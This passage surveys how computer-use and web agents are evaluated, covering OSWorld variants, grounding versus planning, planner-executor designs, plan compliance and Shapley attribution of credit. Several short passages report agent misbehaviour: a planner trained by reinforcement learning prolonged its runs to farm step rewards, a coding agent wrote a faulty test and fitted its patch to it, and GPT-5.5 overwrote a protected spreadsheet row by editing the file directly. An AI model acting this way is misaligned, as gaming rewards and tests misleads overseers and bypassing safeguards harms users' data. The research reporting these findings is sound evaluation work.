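In November 2026, Shi and colleagues published a similar comparison on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. GPT-4o, by then an old model, wrote the instructions in every run, and each of six models was tested at carrying them out. Success ranged from 15.2% with the weakest of the six to 42.8% with BiGrounder, again a factor of 2.8. The table shows three of the six, along with their scores on OSWorld-G-R, a test of grounding on desktop screens.

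| Model that carries out GPT-4o's instructions | Grounding score on OSWorld-G-R | OSWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.2% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.3% | 40.2% |
| BiGrounder-4B | 69.5% | 42.8% |

UI-TARS and Qwen3-VL-4B are only about one point apart on the grounding test, yet Qwen3-VL-4B completed twice as many tasks. Qwen3-VL-4B may be better at interpreting GPT-4o's instructions. The two runs may also have used different set-ups, since Shi and colleagues marked only the Qwen result as their own measurement of an existing model. The comparison between Qwen3-VL-4B and BiGrounder is more reliable because Shi and colleagues ran both. Between these two models, a gain of 4 points in grounding came with a gain of less than 3 points in completed tasks.

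### Longer tasks and a different diagnosis

The original OSWorld has 369 tasks, most of which involve one or two applications. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and agents need roughly 30 steps. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%.

*OSWORLD 2.0*, published in June 2026 by XLANG Lab and collaborators, introduced 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading a guide to the company's rules, collecting receipts from an email account, checking them against bank records and finding the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, played by another model, before submitting the claim.

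Tasks average about 27 checkpoints. An agent must meet all of them to fully complete a task, while the partial score gives credit for those it met. The table shows both measures, along with success on OSWorld-Verified from Alibaba's report, which puts Opus 4.8 a tenth of a point lower. The scores date from June and July 2026, and newer models have since come out.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified, success | OSWorld 2.0, partial score | OSWorld 2.0, full completion |
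|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 79.5% | 40.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 22.3% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 22.1% | 4.6% |

The models are within about 10 points of each other on the short tasks, but their full-completion rates on the long ones differ by a factor of seven. Part of the gap on the long tasks comes from the harness, because the top three models could send several actions in one turn while the others sent one at a time. When limited to one action per turn, Opus 4.8 dropped to 18.5%, still well ahead of the bottom three.

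Opus 4.8 earned an average of 43% of the credit on the tasks it did not complete, so most failures weren't near misses. If it had met each checkpoint independently 94.4% of the time, it would have completed about 21% of the tasks, which is its actual rate, but its partial score would have been about 94%. Instead, its missed checkpoints were concentrated in the same tasks. Some tasks may have been much harder than others, or one early error may have made it miss several checkpoints.

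After reading the trajectories, the researchers concluded that the agents' failures were rarely caused by an inability to operate the interface or write code. In a purchase-order task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was working, but the agent kept following the old ones. In a visa-related task, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. Agents also submitted expense claims without checking for wrong fields or missing documents. All the models devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from and repairing errors.

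Basic control was still a problem, though. In a booking task, an advertisement kept moving across the page. The agent correctly located the ad's close button in the screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the click arrived. A grounding test would count that click as a hit, because the point was inside the button's bounding box in the screenshot.

Precise visual work also remained difficult. It was needed in 45 of the 108 tasks, including one that required rebuilding a mechanical part from an engineering drawing. Claude Opus 4.7's partial score on these tasks was 43.9%, no better than on tasks where the situation changed partway through. Many tasks involve more than one difficulty, so these scores don't isolate the effect of visual precision or of changing situations.

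MMBench-GUI replaced the grounder and measured the change. OSWorld 2.0 instead used labels from a reading of the runs, which recorded whether the agent had handled a difficulty, been blocked by it or never faced it. Nobody reran the tasks with a human doing the clicking, so it is unknown how many more would succeed with better grounding.

### Scoring the subgoals along the way

In September 2026, a group at NVIDIA published *OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores the intermediate stages of a run. It divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and includes only tasks in which later subgoals depend on earlier ones. The main score leaves out subgoals that turned out to be impossible, for example because a menu lacked the necessary option.

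GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, judges each run. For every step, it identifies the subgoal the agent was pursuing, then decides whether the subgoal was possible and whether the step advanced or completed it. Its judgments of whether the agent completed a subgoal matched human labels 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% agreement of independent human reviewers. It was much less reliable at judging whether a step made progress, scoring 74.7 compared with the human reviewers' 94.1.

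The first two numeric columns below show full completion (completing every possible subgoal in the task) and partial completion (the share of possible subgoals completed). The other columns show how often each type of action made progress.

| Model | Tasks with all subgoals done | Subgoals done | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% |
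| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 91.0% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 58.0% | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.1% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 51.6% | 79.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% |

MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.8 27B completed similar shares of tasks but seem to have different weaknesses. About 80% of MiniMax M3's keyboard actions made progress, compared with 39% of its clicks. Wang and colleagues found that MiniMax M3 often missed its target, such as the cross that closes a window. Most of Qwen's clicks made progress, yet it completed only about a third of the tasks. Better grounding, the ability to find a target on the screen, would probably help MiniMax M3 a great deal and Qwen much less.

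The click column reflects planning as well as grounding, because a click that lands exactly where the agent intended makes no progress if the intention was wrong. It also leaves out other uses of the pointer. Opus 4.7 was poor at dragging even though it was good at clicking, and a test of single points can't detect that weakness.

Subgoal scoring can also reveal wasted effort in a successful run. In one task, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to any of them. Claude Sonnet 5 spent an average of 40 steps on each impossible subgoal it attempted, compared with fewer than 10 for Opus 5.

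Opus 4.8 scored 77.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. These results are consistent because the benchmarks set and grade tasks differently. OSWorld-Pro counts a subgoal as done if the judge considers it completed at any step, even if the agent later undoes the work. OSWorld 2.0 checks the final state and includes requirements that the agent has to discover for itself. Working across several applications doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, since Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the OSWorld-Pro tasks that needed at least four applications.

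### Better models, longer tasks or fewer clicks

There are three plausible reasons why researchers stopped naming grounding as the main obstacle: models became better at it, tasks became longer, and agents began to replace clicks with code. The evidence that grounding improved is strong. On MMBench-GUI's grounding test, the best score rose from 74.3% in the original paper to 92.6% in Alibaba's report a year later.

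Success on phones supports this, because phone tasks offer fewer chances to use code. Alibaba's model completed 82.1% of 117 phone tasks designed for screen control alone. Alibaba's researchers reviewed every failed run by Qwen 3.7 Plus on two sets of real-phone tasks. The largest group of failures, 24.7%, came from misreading the page, for example by treating grey placeholder text as something the user had typed. Trouble with scroll wheels, sliders and date pickers accounted for 9.1%. No category covers taps that missed their target.

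Longer tasks could explain much of the fall in scores, even if agents' error rate per step stayed the same. If Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of tasks that take 30 steps, the horizon formula implies that it gets 99.4% of steps right. On OSWorld 2.0, it averaged about 190 steps when taking one action at a time. At the same accuracy per step, it would complete 32% of the tasks, but it completed 18.5%. By this estimate, length accounts for about four fifths of the drop. The estimate is rough because agents can repair mistakes and because 30 steps is a general average, not Opus 4.8's own.

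Other results suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed only 20–24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, although they completed none of those over 163 minutes. Only 11% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were also easy for agents. Some of these short tasks depend on timing or checking an image, which people do almost without thinking.

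Breaking a long task into short ones doesn't necessarily help either. In *OS-Marathon*, Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 repetitive tasks, such as entering a pile of receipts into an expense form. When an orchestrator assigned each item to a separate agent, the errors of earlier agents carried over to later ones. An entry in the wrong field could displace the next entry, and a wrong amount would make the total wrong.

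Separate calls worked much better in the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, where voting settled each move before the next call began, than in OS-Marathon, where the agents shared a form that could already contain mistakes. Wu and colleagues got better results by showing the agent how a person had handled a few items. Some of the agents' errors therefore came from trouble working out the procedure, a planning problem whose effects multiply when the procedure is repeated.

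Agents need less grounding when they use code. For example, a single command can rename 50 files, replacing a long series of clicks, each of which could miss. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, commands typed into a terminal made up 40.7% of the model's actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 used code or direct access to files and services for 78% of its activity on OSWorld 2.0, while Opus 4.7 divided its work evenly between code and the screen.

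This makes a rise in success on desktop tasks harder to interpret, since an agent can improve without getting better at clicking. But code is unlikely to be the main reason grounding has become less of an obstacle, because the best models also do well on grounding tests and phone tasks, and about 90% of Opus 4.8's clicks on OSWorld-Pro made progress. MiniMax M3's missed clicks suggest that grounding is still a serious obstacle for some weaker models.

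Working through code can also cause some of the failures that researchers now emphasise. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows. Opus 4.7 relied more on the visible interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it missed one of the approvals. These two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs on OSWorld 2.0. An agent that does this can't misplace a click, but it may miss a warning or locked cell that would have stopped a person.

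## Agents built in two parts and agents built as one

An evaluator doesn't need to know how a calendar agent works to give it one score for choosing the update tool and another for entering 15:00. Some agents use one model to plan and a separate model to execute. In others, one model writes its intention and its action in a single output, and it is less clear what the two scores describe.

### Plan-and-Act

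*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for websites built from two copies of the open model Llama-3.3-70B, one trained to plan and the other to execute. The planner turns a request into high-level steps. When asked to follow the top contributor of a GitHub project, it writes two steps: go to the "Contributors" section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor reads these steps and the code of the current page, and returns one action, such as a click on a particular link.

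Training the planner required example plans, which are scarce. The researchers therefore collected successful runs and had another model write a plan to fit the actions already taken in each one. GPT-4o then produced 15,000 more plans in the same style.

The table shows success on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, for some of the combinations tested. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

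| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor | Effect of training the executor (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 36.4% | +27 points |
| Untrained | 14.2% | 17.2% | +3 |
| Trained on the benchmark's 1,113 examples | 22.4% | 16.4% | −6 |
| Trained on those, synthetic runs and 15,000 extra plans | 29.6% | 42.4% | +13 |
| The same, with a new plan after every action | 44.2% | 48.5% | +4 |

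Training the executor helped a lot with one planner and apparently did harm with another, though the 6-point drop is only 10 tasks. If the two parts were independent, the training would have multiplied success by about the same factor with both planners. The executor's skill depends on which planner it works with, so an evaluator can't measure it once and reuse the result.

A bad plan can also hurt an agent's performance. A trained executor with no planner completed 36.4% of the tasks, while one that received the untrained planner's steps completed 17.2%. The comparison isn't exact, because the first executor had learned to act without plans. Erdogan and colleagues think the plans didn't suit these websites and confused the executor.

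A fixed plan also leaves some decisions to the executor. The planner can't name the top contributor before the page is opened, so it can only write "identify the top contributor". When the planner wrote a new plan after every action, it could put the name into the next step. This raised success with the best executor from 43.6% to 53.9%, and adding written reasoning before each plan and action raised it to 57.6%. But a planner that replans after every action does most of its work during the run, and a test of its first plan would miss that work.

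### A planner that learns by practice

At Apple, Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues (2026), in *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation*, divided an iPhone agent in a similar way but trained the two parts by different methods. The planner, with 8 billion parameters, looks at the screen and writes the next step and an outline of the rest. A 3-billion-parameter grounder turns the step into a tap or another action at particular coordinates. (A Gemini model handles swipes.)

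They reasoned that grounding is a fairly fixed mapping from words to places, which a model can learn from labelled examples. Planning requires adapting to surprises and recovering from mistakes, so they used reinforcement learning, which takes more resources, only for the planner. The planner trained on as many as 512 virtual iPhones at once, while one Gemini model graded each step and another graded the whole run.

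On UINavBench, which uses real iPhone apps, success rose from 16.7% before this practice to 32.4% after it. The grounder stayed frozen, so the improvement must have come from the planner. Some of the gain, probably a small part, may reflect a better fit between the two parts, because a step that the grounder couldn't locate earned no reward, which would train the planner to use wording the grounder could handle. On AndroidWorld, a set of Android tasks, a different model did the grounding, and success still rose from 4.7% to 32.8%. On a third benchmark, built from artificial iPhone apps, the same planner got slightly worse.

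In an earlier training run, each approved step earned 1 point and a completed task earned 10, with up to 30 steps allowed. The planner learned to prolong its runs to collect more points, so a planner can evidently score well on individual steps without completing the task. In the later runs, credit for future steps shrank quickly the further away they were, while the reward for finishing kept its full value.

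### When the plan is only text

Many agents use one model for both planning and execution, including Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent and UI-TARS when it works alone. Such a model may write "set the start time to 15:00" and then produce the action in the same output. But it may not base the action on that sentence, as in the run that noted 15:00 and entered 13:00. In a two-part agent, the planner's message is an input to the executor, so an evaluator can read or change it.

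Even finding the plan can be difficult. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge whether an agent followed its plan. The judge first looks for a section labelled as a plan. If there is none, it tries to infer a plan from the agent's "thinking" or to-do list. If that fails, it reports that it can't find a plan, which could happen even if the agent completed the task perfectly.

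In September 2026, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested how far a declared plan governs what an agent does. The model first chose one of four planning modes:

- **Predefined:** write the whole plan and follow it without changes.
- **Sequential:** carry out one step, then revise the rest.
- **Hierarchical:** divide the task into subgoals and give each to a worker.
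- **Search:** write several plans, run each of them, and keep the run that a judge prefers.

One condition only added the plan to the prompt of an ordinary agent, which chose one action at a time. In another, the harness sent the task to an executor built for the declared mode, so the program enforced the plan's structure.

The ordinary agent often departed from its plan. The share of runs that completed every declared step in order ranged from 12% to 68%, depending on the model and benchmark, and fell sharply for longer plans. On ALFWorld's household tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 37% of its plans with four or five steps and 21% of those with six or seven. Compounding would explain that drop, since an agent with an 80% chance of keeping to each step would complete about 37% of the shorter plans and 23% of the longer ones. For Gemma-4-26B, the share fell from 50% to 5%, a much larger drop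 than compounding would explain.

These shares are rough. A program matched steps to actions, and on a sample of 100 runs its agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35, so a precise score for how well an agent followed its plan means little.

The next table gives success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in open-source software, and the other two benchmarks involve websites.

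| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Executor for the declared mode | Best single mode for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |

Oota and colleagues emphasise that success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Those figures come from using the best mode on every task, whatever mode the model had declared. When the executor matched the declared mode, success reached 72% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on SWE-bench Verified. On WebArena, success was then slightly lower than with the plan in the prompt.

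Search also gets several attempts at each task, so the researchers gave the ordinary agent three attempts and the same judge. Search still led by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld. Hierarchical execution, which doesn't run competing plans, reached 84% there. The executors clearly help on these tasks, but perhaps for reasons other than keeping the agent to its plan. For example, giving each subgoal to a separate worker may also spare each worker a long and distracting history.

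The models were poor at choosing a mode. Shuffling their choices among the tasks would have produced about the same success rate, so the choices seem to reflect general habits more than the task at hand. A judge's grades for the plans also predicted success poorly. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's plans for the ordinary agent scored 2.84 out of 3, and the agent completed 48% of the tasks. DeepSeek's search plans scored only 2.53 but led to success on 91%. Within each mode, the correlation between a plan's grade and success never exceeded 0.18, although the grades were bunched near the top of the scale, which tends to keep any correlation low.

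### Following a poor plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, supplied the plan and then altered it. They examined 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software bugs, with four models. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. Their compliance score combines three measures:

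compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run. Order is the share of planned phases whose first appearances are in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases from outside the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits without any tests gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, so its compliance is about 0.63.

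All four models fixed fewer bugs with no plan than with the standard one. Leaving a single phase out of the plan often hurt performance more than removing the whole plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small tend to reproduce bugs even without instructions, but they did so less consistently when the plan listed the other three phases and omitted reproduction, apparently because they treated the omission as guidance to skip it.

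Changing the plan broke DeepSeek-R1's execution. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote tool calls as plain text that the harness couldn't run, on 349 of the 497 tasks in the main benchmark. Adding a harmless final step, summarizing the changes, led to the same failure on 413 tasks. This complicates the conclusion that a bad plan is worse than none, because much of the damage to this model had little to do with the plan's strategy. An evaluator who scored only the tool calls would have blamed execution for a failure that the change in plan triggered.

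Some departures from the plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs, and its failed runs complied slightly more than its successful ones, though that difference could be chance. Across the four models, 31 bugs were consistently solved only when there was no plan. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent with a plan had written a faulty test for the bug and then kept changing its patch to satisfy the test. Scoring compliance as execution would have rewarded it for this. (They also suspect that models remembered some of the fixes from training.)

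Other departures from the plan look more like forgetting, since repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success for all four models. A low compliance score can therefore mean either that an agent forgot a good plan or that it rightly abandoned a bad one.

### Plans as resources for action

An older objection is that the distinction between planning and execution is itself mistaken. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) begins with two ways of navigating the open sea, borrowed from Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets out for the destination and responds to the wind and waves along the way. Scoring the second navigator on keeping to a course would measure the wrong thing.

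*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) distinguishes two views of how an agent uses a plan. In the first view, the plan is a program and the agent runs it. In the second, the plan is more like directions in ordinary language, "one resource among others in continually redeciding what to do". For example, someone told to turn left at the bank still has to recognise the bank and find a way round if the road is closed.

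Agre went further, arguing that the structure an observer sees in behaviour can come from constant interaction with the surroundings rather than from a plan. His main example was Pengi, a program he and Chapman wrote to play a video game. An evaluator could attribute Pengi's moves to good plans and bad execution, even though no plan produced them.

Coding agents fit the second view quite well, because they receive the plan as ordinary language and reinterpret it at every step. When Liu and colleagues changed the plan so that reproducing the bug came after patching it, Devstral-small often still reproduced the bug first.

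How much an agent needs to reconsider its plan depends on the task. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that chose one tool call at a time with agents that wrote all the calls in advance and replanned only when a call failed. On questions about databases and Wikipedia articles, both were about equally accurate in most cases, and the agents that planned in advance typically used a third to half as many tokens.

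There were exceptions in both directions. Gemini-3-Flash answered 84.5% of the questions in one database test with full plans and 69.1% step by step. It repeated a call with the same arguments on 29% of the questions when it worked step by step, compared with 2% when it planned ahead. On questions that combined several Wikipedia lookups, Qwen3-235B scored 10 points higher step by step than with full plans.

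Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025) also argue for planning ahead in *Beyond ReAct*, saying that agents that decide one step at a time get trapped by choices that look good locally. Plan-and-Act gained from constant replanning, which suggests the opposite, but its tasks were different. In Otani and colleagues' tests, a bad call often returned nothing, which was a cue to replan, whereas a wrong click on a website usually opens another page that looks normal. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks and accept that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploration.

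Separating the roles can also lose information. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, tested GPT-4o as a single agent and as a system with a separate planner, executor and memory. Each configuration attempted 15 tasks, with 6 to 25 distractors.

| Measure | Single agent | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of arguments, out of 10 | 8.08 | 7.12 |
| Choice of tools, out of 10 | 7.80 | 6.94 |
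| Awareness of dependencies, out of 10 | 5.95 | 5.67 |
| Effectiveness of planning, out of 10 | 4.77 | 4.63 |
| Time with 6 distractors | 71 seconds | 189 seconds |
| Time with 25 distractors | 231 seconds | 260 seconds |

The separated system's largest loss was in the accuracy of arguments, where a handover would be expected to cause errors. If a planner writes "move the meeting to Thursday afternoon", the executor may have to guess the hour. The separated system's running time grew by a factor of 1.4, compared with 3.2 for the single system, but it was still slower at the heaviest load. Both designs completed every task, and with so few tasks the smaller differences in quality may be noise.

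### Measuring a split that may not exist inside

The usual reply to the objection is that a distinction can be useful for measurement even if it doesn't describe a mechanism. A hospital can respond differently to a misplaced decimal point and a wrong dosing formula without knowing whether the physician's brain has a separate part for planning. Likewise, a harness can block a tool call that contains the wrong time, whether the agent has one model or two.

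This reply is correct but limited. The experiments with plans and harnesses change what goes into an agent and record what comes out, so they can't establish whether a single model keeps planning and execution separate internally. They can show whether the two scores predict the effects of a developer's changes, which is enough for many purposes.

The scores become misleading when people treat "weak execution" as a property of the executor alone. In Plan-and-Act, the benefit of training the executor depended heavily on the planner. If a developer measured that benefit with one planner and then used another, the training could make the agent worse. Treating a single model's written plan as the cause of its actions is even riskier, since Oota and colleagues found that agents often act differently from what they declare.

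One practical check is to change one part, hold the other fixed, and score both again. Duan and colleagues froze the grounder, so it was reasonable to credit the planner with the improvement. With DeepSeek-R1, a different plan was enough to ruin the tool calls. When changing the plan moves the execution score that much, the score measures the combination of plan and model and may not hold for the next plan.

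## Replacing one part with a perfect one to see what it costs

If an evaluator replaces one part of an agent with a perfect one, called an *oracle*, the rise in the agent's success rate shows how much the old part was lowering it. In SeeAct, the oracle was a human who found the elements, and in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, it was the correct plan. MMBench-GUI swapped in a better part that was still far from perfect.

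### A formula with room for recovery

SayCan's figures gave a rate for execution only if no task ever succeeded on a bad plan. Agents do sometimes recover from bad plans, so a fuller formula needs a second term:

P(success) = P(good plan) × P(good execution, given a good plan) + P(bad plan) × P(recovery)

Suppose an agent tries to move the auditors' meeting in 100 separate runs. It chooses a sound plan in 80 of them and carries it out correctly three quarters of the time, which gives 60 successes. In the 20 runs without a sound plan, it creates a second event. In two of those, it reads the calendar back, notices the duplicate and deletes the Tuesday meeting.

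0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62

The formula also predicts how the success rate would change if one part were perfect. The rate would rise to 0.75 with perfect planning, a gain of 13 percentage points, and to 0.82 with perfect execution, a gain of 20.

Bad plans account for 18 of the 38 failures, but perfect planning would add only 13 successes. The agent would still fail to carry out a quarter of the 20 newly sound plans, leaving 15 successes, and two of those 20 runs had already succeeded. The forecast of a 20-point gain from perfect execution assumes that the agent would still recover from only one in ten bad plans. An executor that checks its own work would probably catch more duplicates, which would raise the gain above 20 points.

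### Why scores from separate tests can't be multiplied

Evaluators rarely know these probabilities. They are more likely to have scores from separate tests, such as 80% for planning and 75% for execution, which multiply to 60%. That number means little if the tests used different tasks, since one set may be much harder than the other.

Using the same tasks doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the agent plans and executes all of them correctly. On the hard half, it plans 60% of tasks correctly and executes 50% of sound plans. Its average scores are 80% for planning and 75% for execution, which multiply to 60%, but it completes 65% of the tasks because it both plans and executes better on the easy ones.

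The difficulty of a plan also depends on which model carries it out. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as the planner with eight executors on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs. The success rate was 76.2% with MiniMax-M2.7 as the executor and 11.8% with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. A planning score of 80% could therefore go with very different success rates.

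Planning can also depend on execution. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes a system that generates a video of a task, such as cooking fried rice, and plans each action from the frames it has produced so far. Adding a memory, with the planner and executor unchanged, raised the judged accuracy of the plans by 7.49%, apparently because errors in earlier frames had been misleading the planner.

### Four combinations and the Shapley split

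A better approach is to run the same tasks with each combination of ordinary and perfect parts. The success rates below are invented.

| | Agent's own execution | Perfect execution |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own planning | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Perfect planning | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The gain from perfect planning depends on whether execution is already perfect. Replacing the planner first raises success by 0.15, from 0.30 to 0.45, while replacing it after execution is perfect raises success by 0.35, from 0.60 to 0.95. Perfect execution likewise adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second.

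The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages a part's contribution over all the orders in which the parts could arrive:

planning: (0.15 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.25

execution: (0.30 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.40

The two values add up to 0.65, the full difference between 0.30 and 0.95. Neither part accounts for the remaining 0.05, which might come from impossible tasks or calendar service outages.

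The *interaction* is the extra gain from replacing both parts, beyond the sum of what each achieves alone:

0.95 − 0.45 − 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.20

The interaction should be positive when some runs have both a bad plan and bad execution, because fixing only one leaves the other. In the earlier example, where the formula gave 0.62, the interaction is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

The Shapley value gives each part half of the interaction, so planning gets 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 and execution gets 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. This shares credit fairly, but it overstates the gain for a developer who can repair only one part. Perfecting only the planner would gain 0.15.

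### Real agents in two-by-two tables

Jiang and colleagues also ran this two-by-two design, with a weaker and a stronger model in each role. The first three rows below use Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. The last row uses MiniMax-M2.7 as the weaker model and GLM-5.1 as the stronger. The first four numeric columns are success rates, and the last three are in percentage points.

| Test | Both weak | Strong planner | Strong executor | Both strong | Planner's Shapley value | Executor's Shapley value | Interaction (derived) |
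|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench (patient records), Qwen | 60.0% | 88.0% | 62.0% | 92.0% | +29.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| FinanceBench (company filings), Qwen | 28.7% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 57.3% | −5.7 | +34.3 | +6.0 |
| SWE-bench Lite (software bugs), Qwen | 28.2% | 40.3% | 19.8% | 47.6% | +20.0 | −0.5 | +15.7 |
| SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax and GLM | 20.2% | 54.7% | 52.0% | 68.0% | +25.3 | +22.6 | −18.5 |

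On the first two tests, nearly all the improvement came from one role. Jiang and colleagues suggest that MedAgentBench depends on choosing the right request to a records system, which is a planning decision, while FinanceBench involves long stretches of reading documents.

The executor's value in the third row is misleadingly close to zero because it averages two opposite effects. The stronger executor lowered success by 8.4 points when it worked from the weak planner's instructions and raised it by 7.3 points when it worked from the strong planner's. With the larger models, upgrading either the planner or the executor alone raised success by more than 30 points, and upgrading the other as well added much less. Perhaps a strong model in either role could make up for a weak one in the other.

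Jiang and colleagues conclude that a developer can find the limiting role with one pair of models and rely on the answer for others. The direction of the result mostly held across pairs, but its size varied. On FinanceBench, the executor's value fell from 34.3 points with the Qwen models to 6.0 with MiniMax and GLM. The stronger models were also far from perfect, so a small value may only mean that the upgrade was small.

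Each additional part doubles the number of combinations to run. In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) divided the work of agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the query, and giving the final answer. They assigned each role to one of two versions of the same model, from before or after reinforcement learning, and tested all 16 combinations. The two versions wrote each run together, and each controlled only its assigned roles.

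For Llama-3.2-3B, training raised accuracy on simple factual questions from 12.6% to 44.2%. Giving the untrained model the trained version's reasoning raised accuracy by 0.1 points, while giving it the trained version's decisions lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Giving it both raised accuracy by 6.4 points. Reasoning had a Shapley value of 10.3 points, almost all from its combined effect with other roles.

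One version of Qwen2.5-3B showed the opposite pattern. When each of its four trained roles was added separately to the untrained model, the gains summed to 34.6 points, but the fully trained model gained only 19.5. Several of the improvements must have fixed the same failures.

The credit each role receives also depends on the scoring rule. For Qwen2.5-7B, the final-answer role received 38% of the credit when answers had to match exactly and −5% under more lenient scoring. Training had mostly taught that role to put answers in the required format.

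Interactions can also arise during training. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a planner directs worker agents on questions that need several lookups. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 47.6% when only the planner received separate credit, to 48.0% when only the workers did, and to 50.8% with the full method, which credited both.

### What the stand-in changes

The measured value of a part also depends on what replaces it. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compares several interventions on individual agents in a team. Removing an agent lowered success in 91% of cases. Replacing its model with GPT-OSS-120B typically had less than half as large an effect, and it raised success in 46% of cases. Rewriting its prompt raised success in 61%. An agent that seems essential when removed can therefore seem unimportant when the evaluator only swaps its model.

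Removing the planner can also make planning look harmful. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports results for all 32 combinations of five components around a small language model. Tool use raised accuracy on questions about Wikipedia articles by an average of 17.7 points, while the planning component lowered it by 2.9. This result applies to only one planner, which may have distracted the model with poor plans. A perfect planner might still have helped a great deal.

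Supplying a perfect plan also makes the prompt longer, which could itself affect the score. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) controlled for this with shuffled text of the same length, and the real plans still scored about 7 points higher.

Results are hardest to interpret when replacing a part with a perfect one doesn't improve the agent's performance. In *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, Alzahrani (2026) studied an investment agent without a language model in a simulated market that switches between good times, stagnation and crisis. A detector estimates the state of the market, a generator produces possible future returns, and an allocator chooses the investments.

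The detector was poor, but replacing its output with the correct answers made no measurable difference because the generator discarded most of the information it received. Even with perfect information, the generator reproduced only 29% of the true difference in average returns between good times and crisis. The results improved sharply when Alzahrani bypassed the generator. The value of a better detector remained unknown because nobody had tested one with a generator that would use its output, and Alzahrani records such results as "unresolved".

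Planners and executors can hide each other's faults in the same way. If an agent ignores the plan in its prompt, supplying a perfect plan won't raise its success rate, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the agent's planning was already good.

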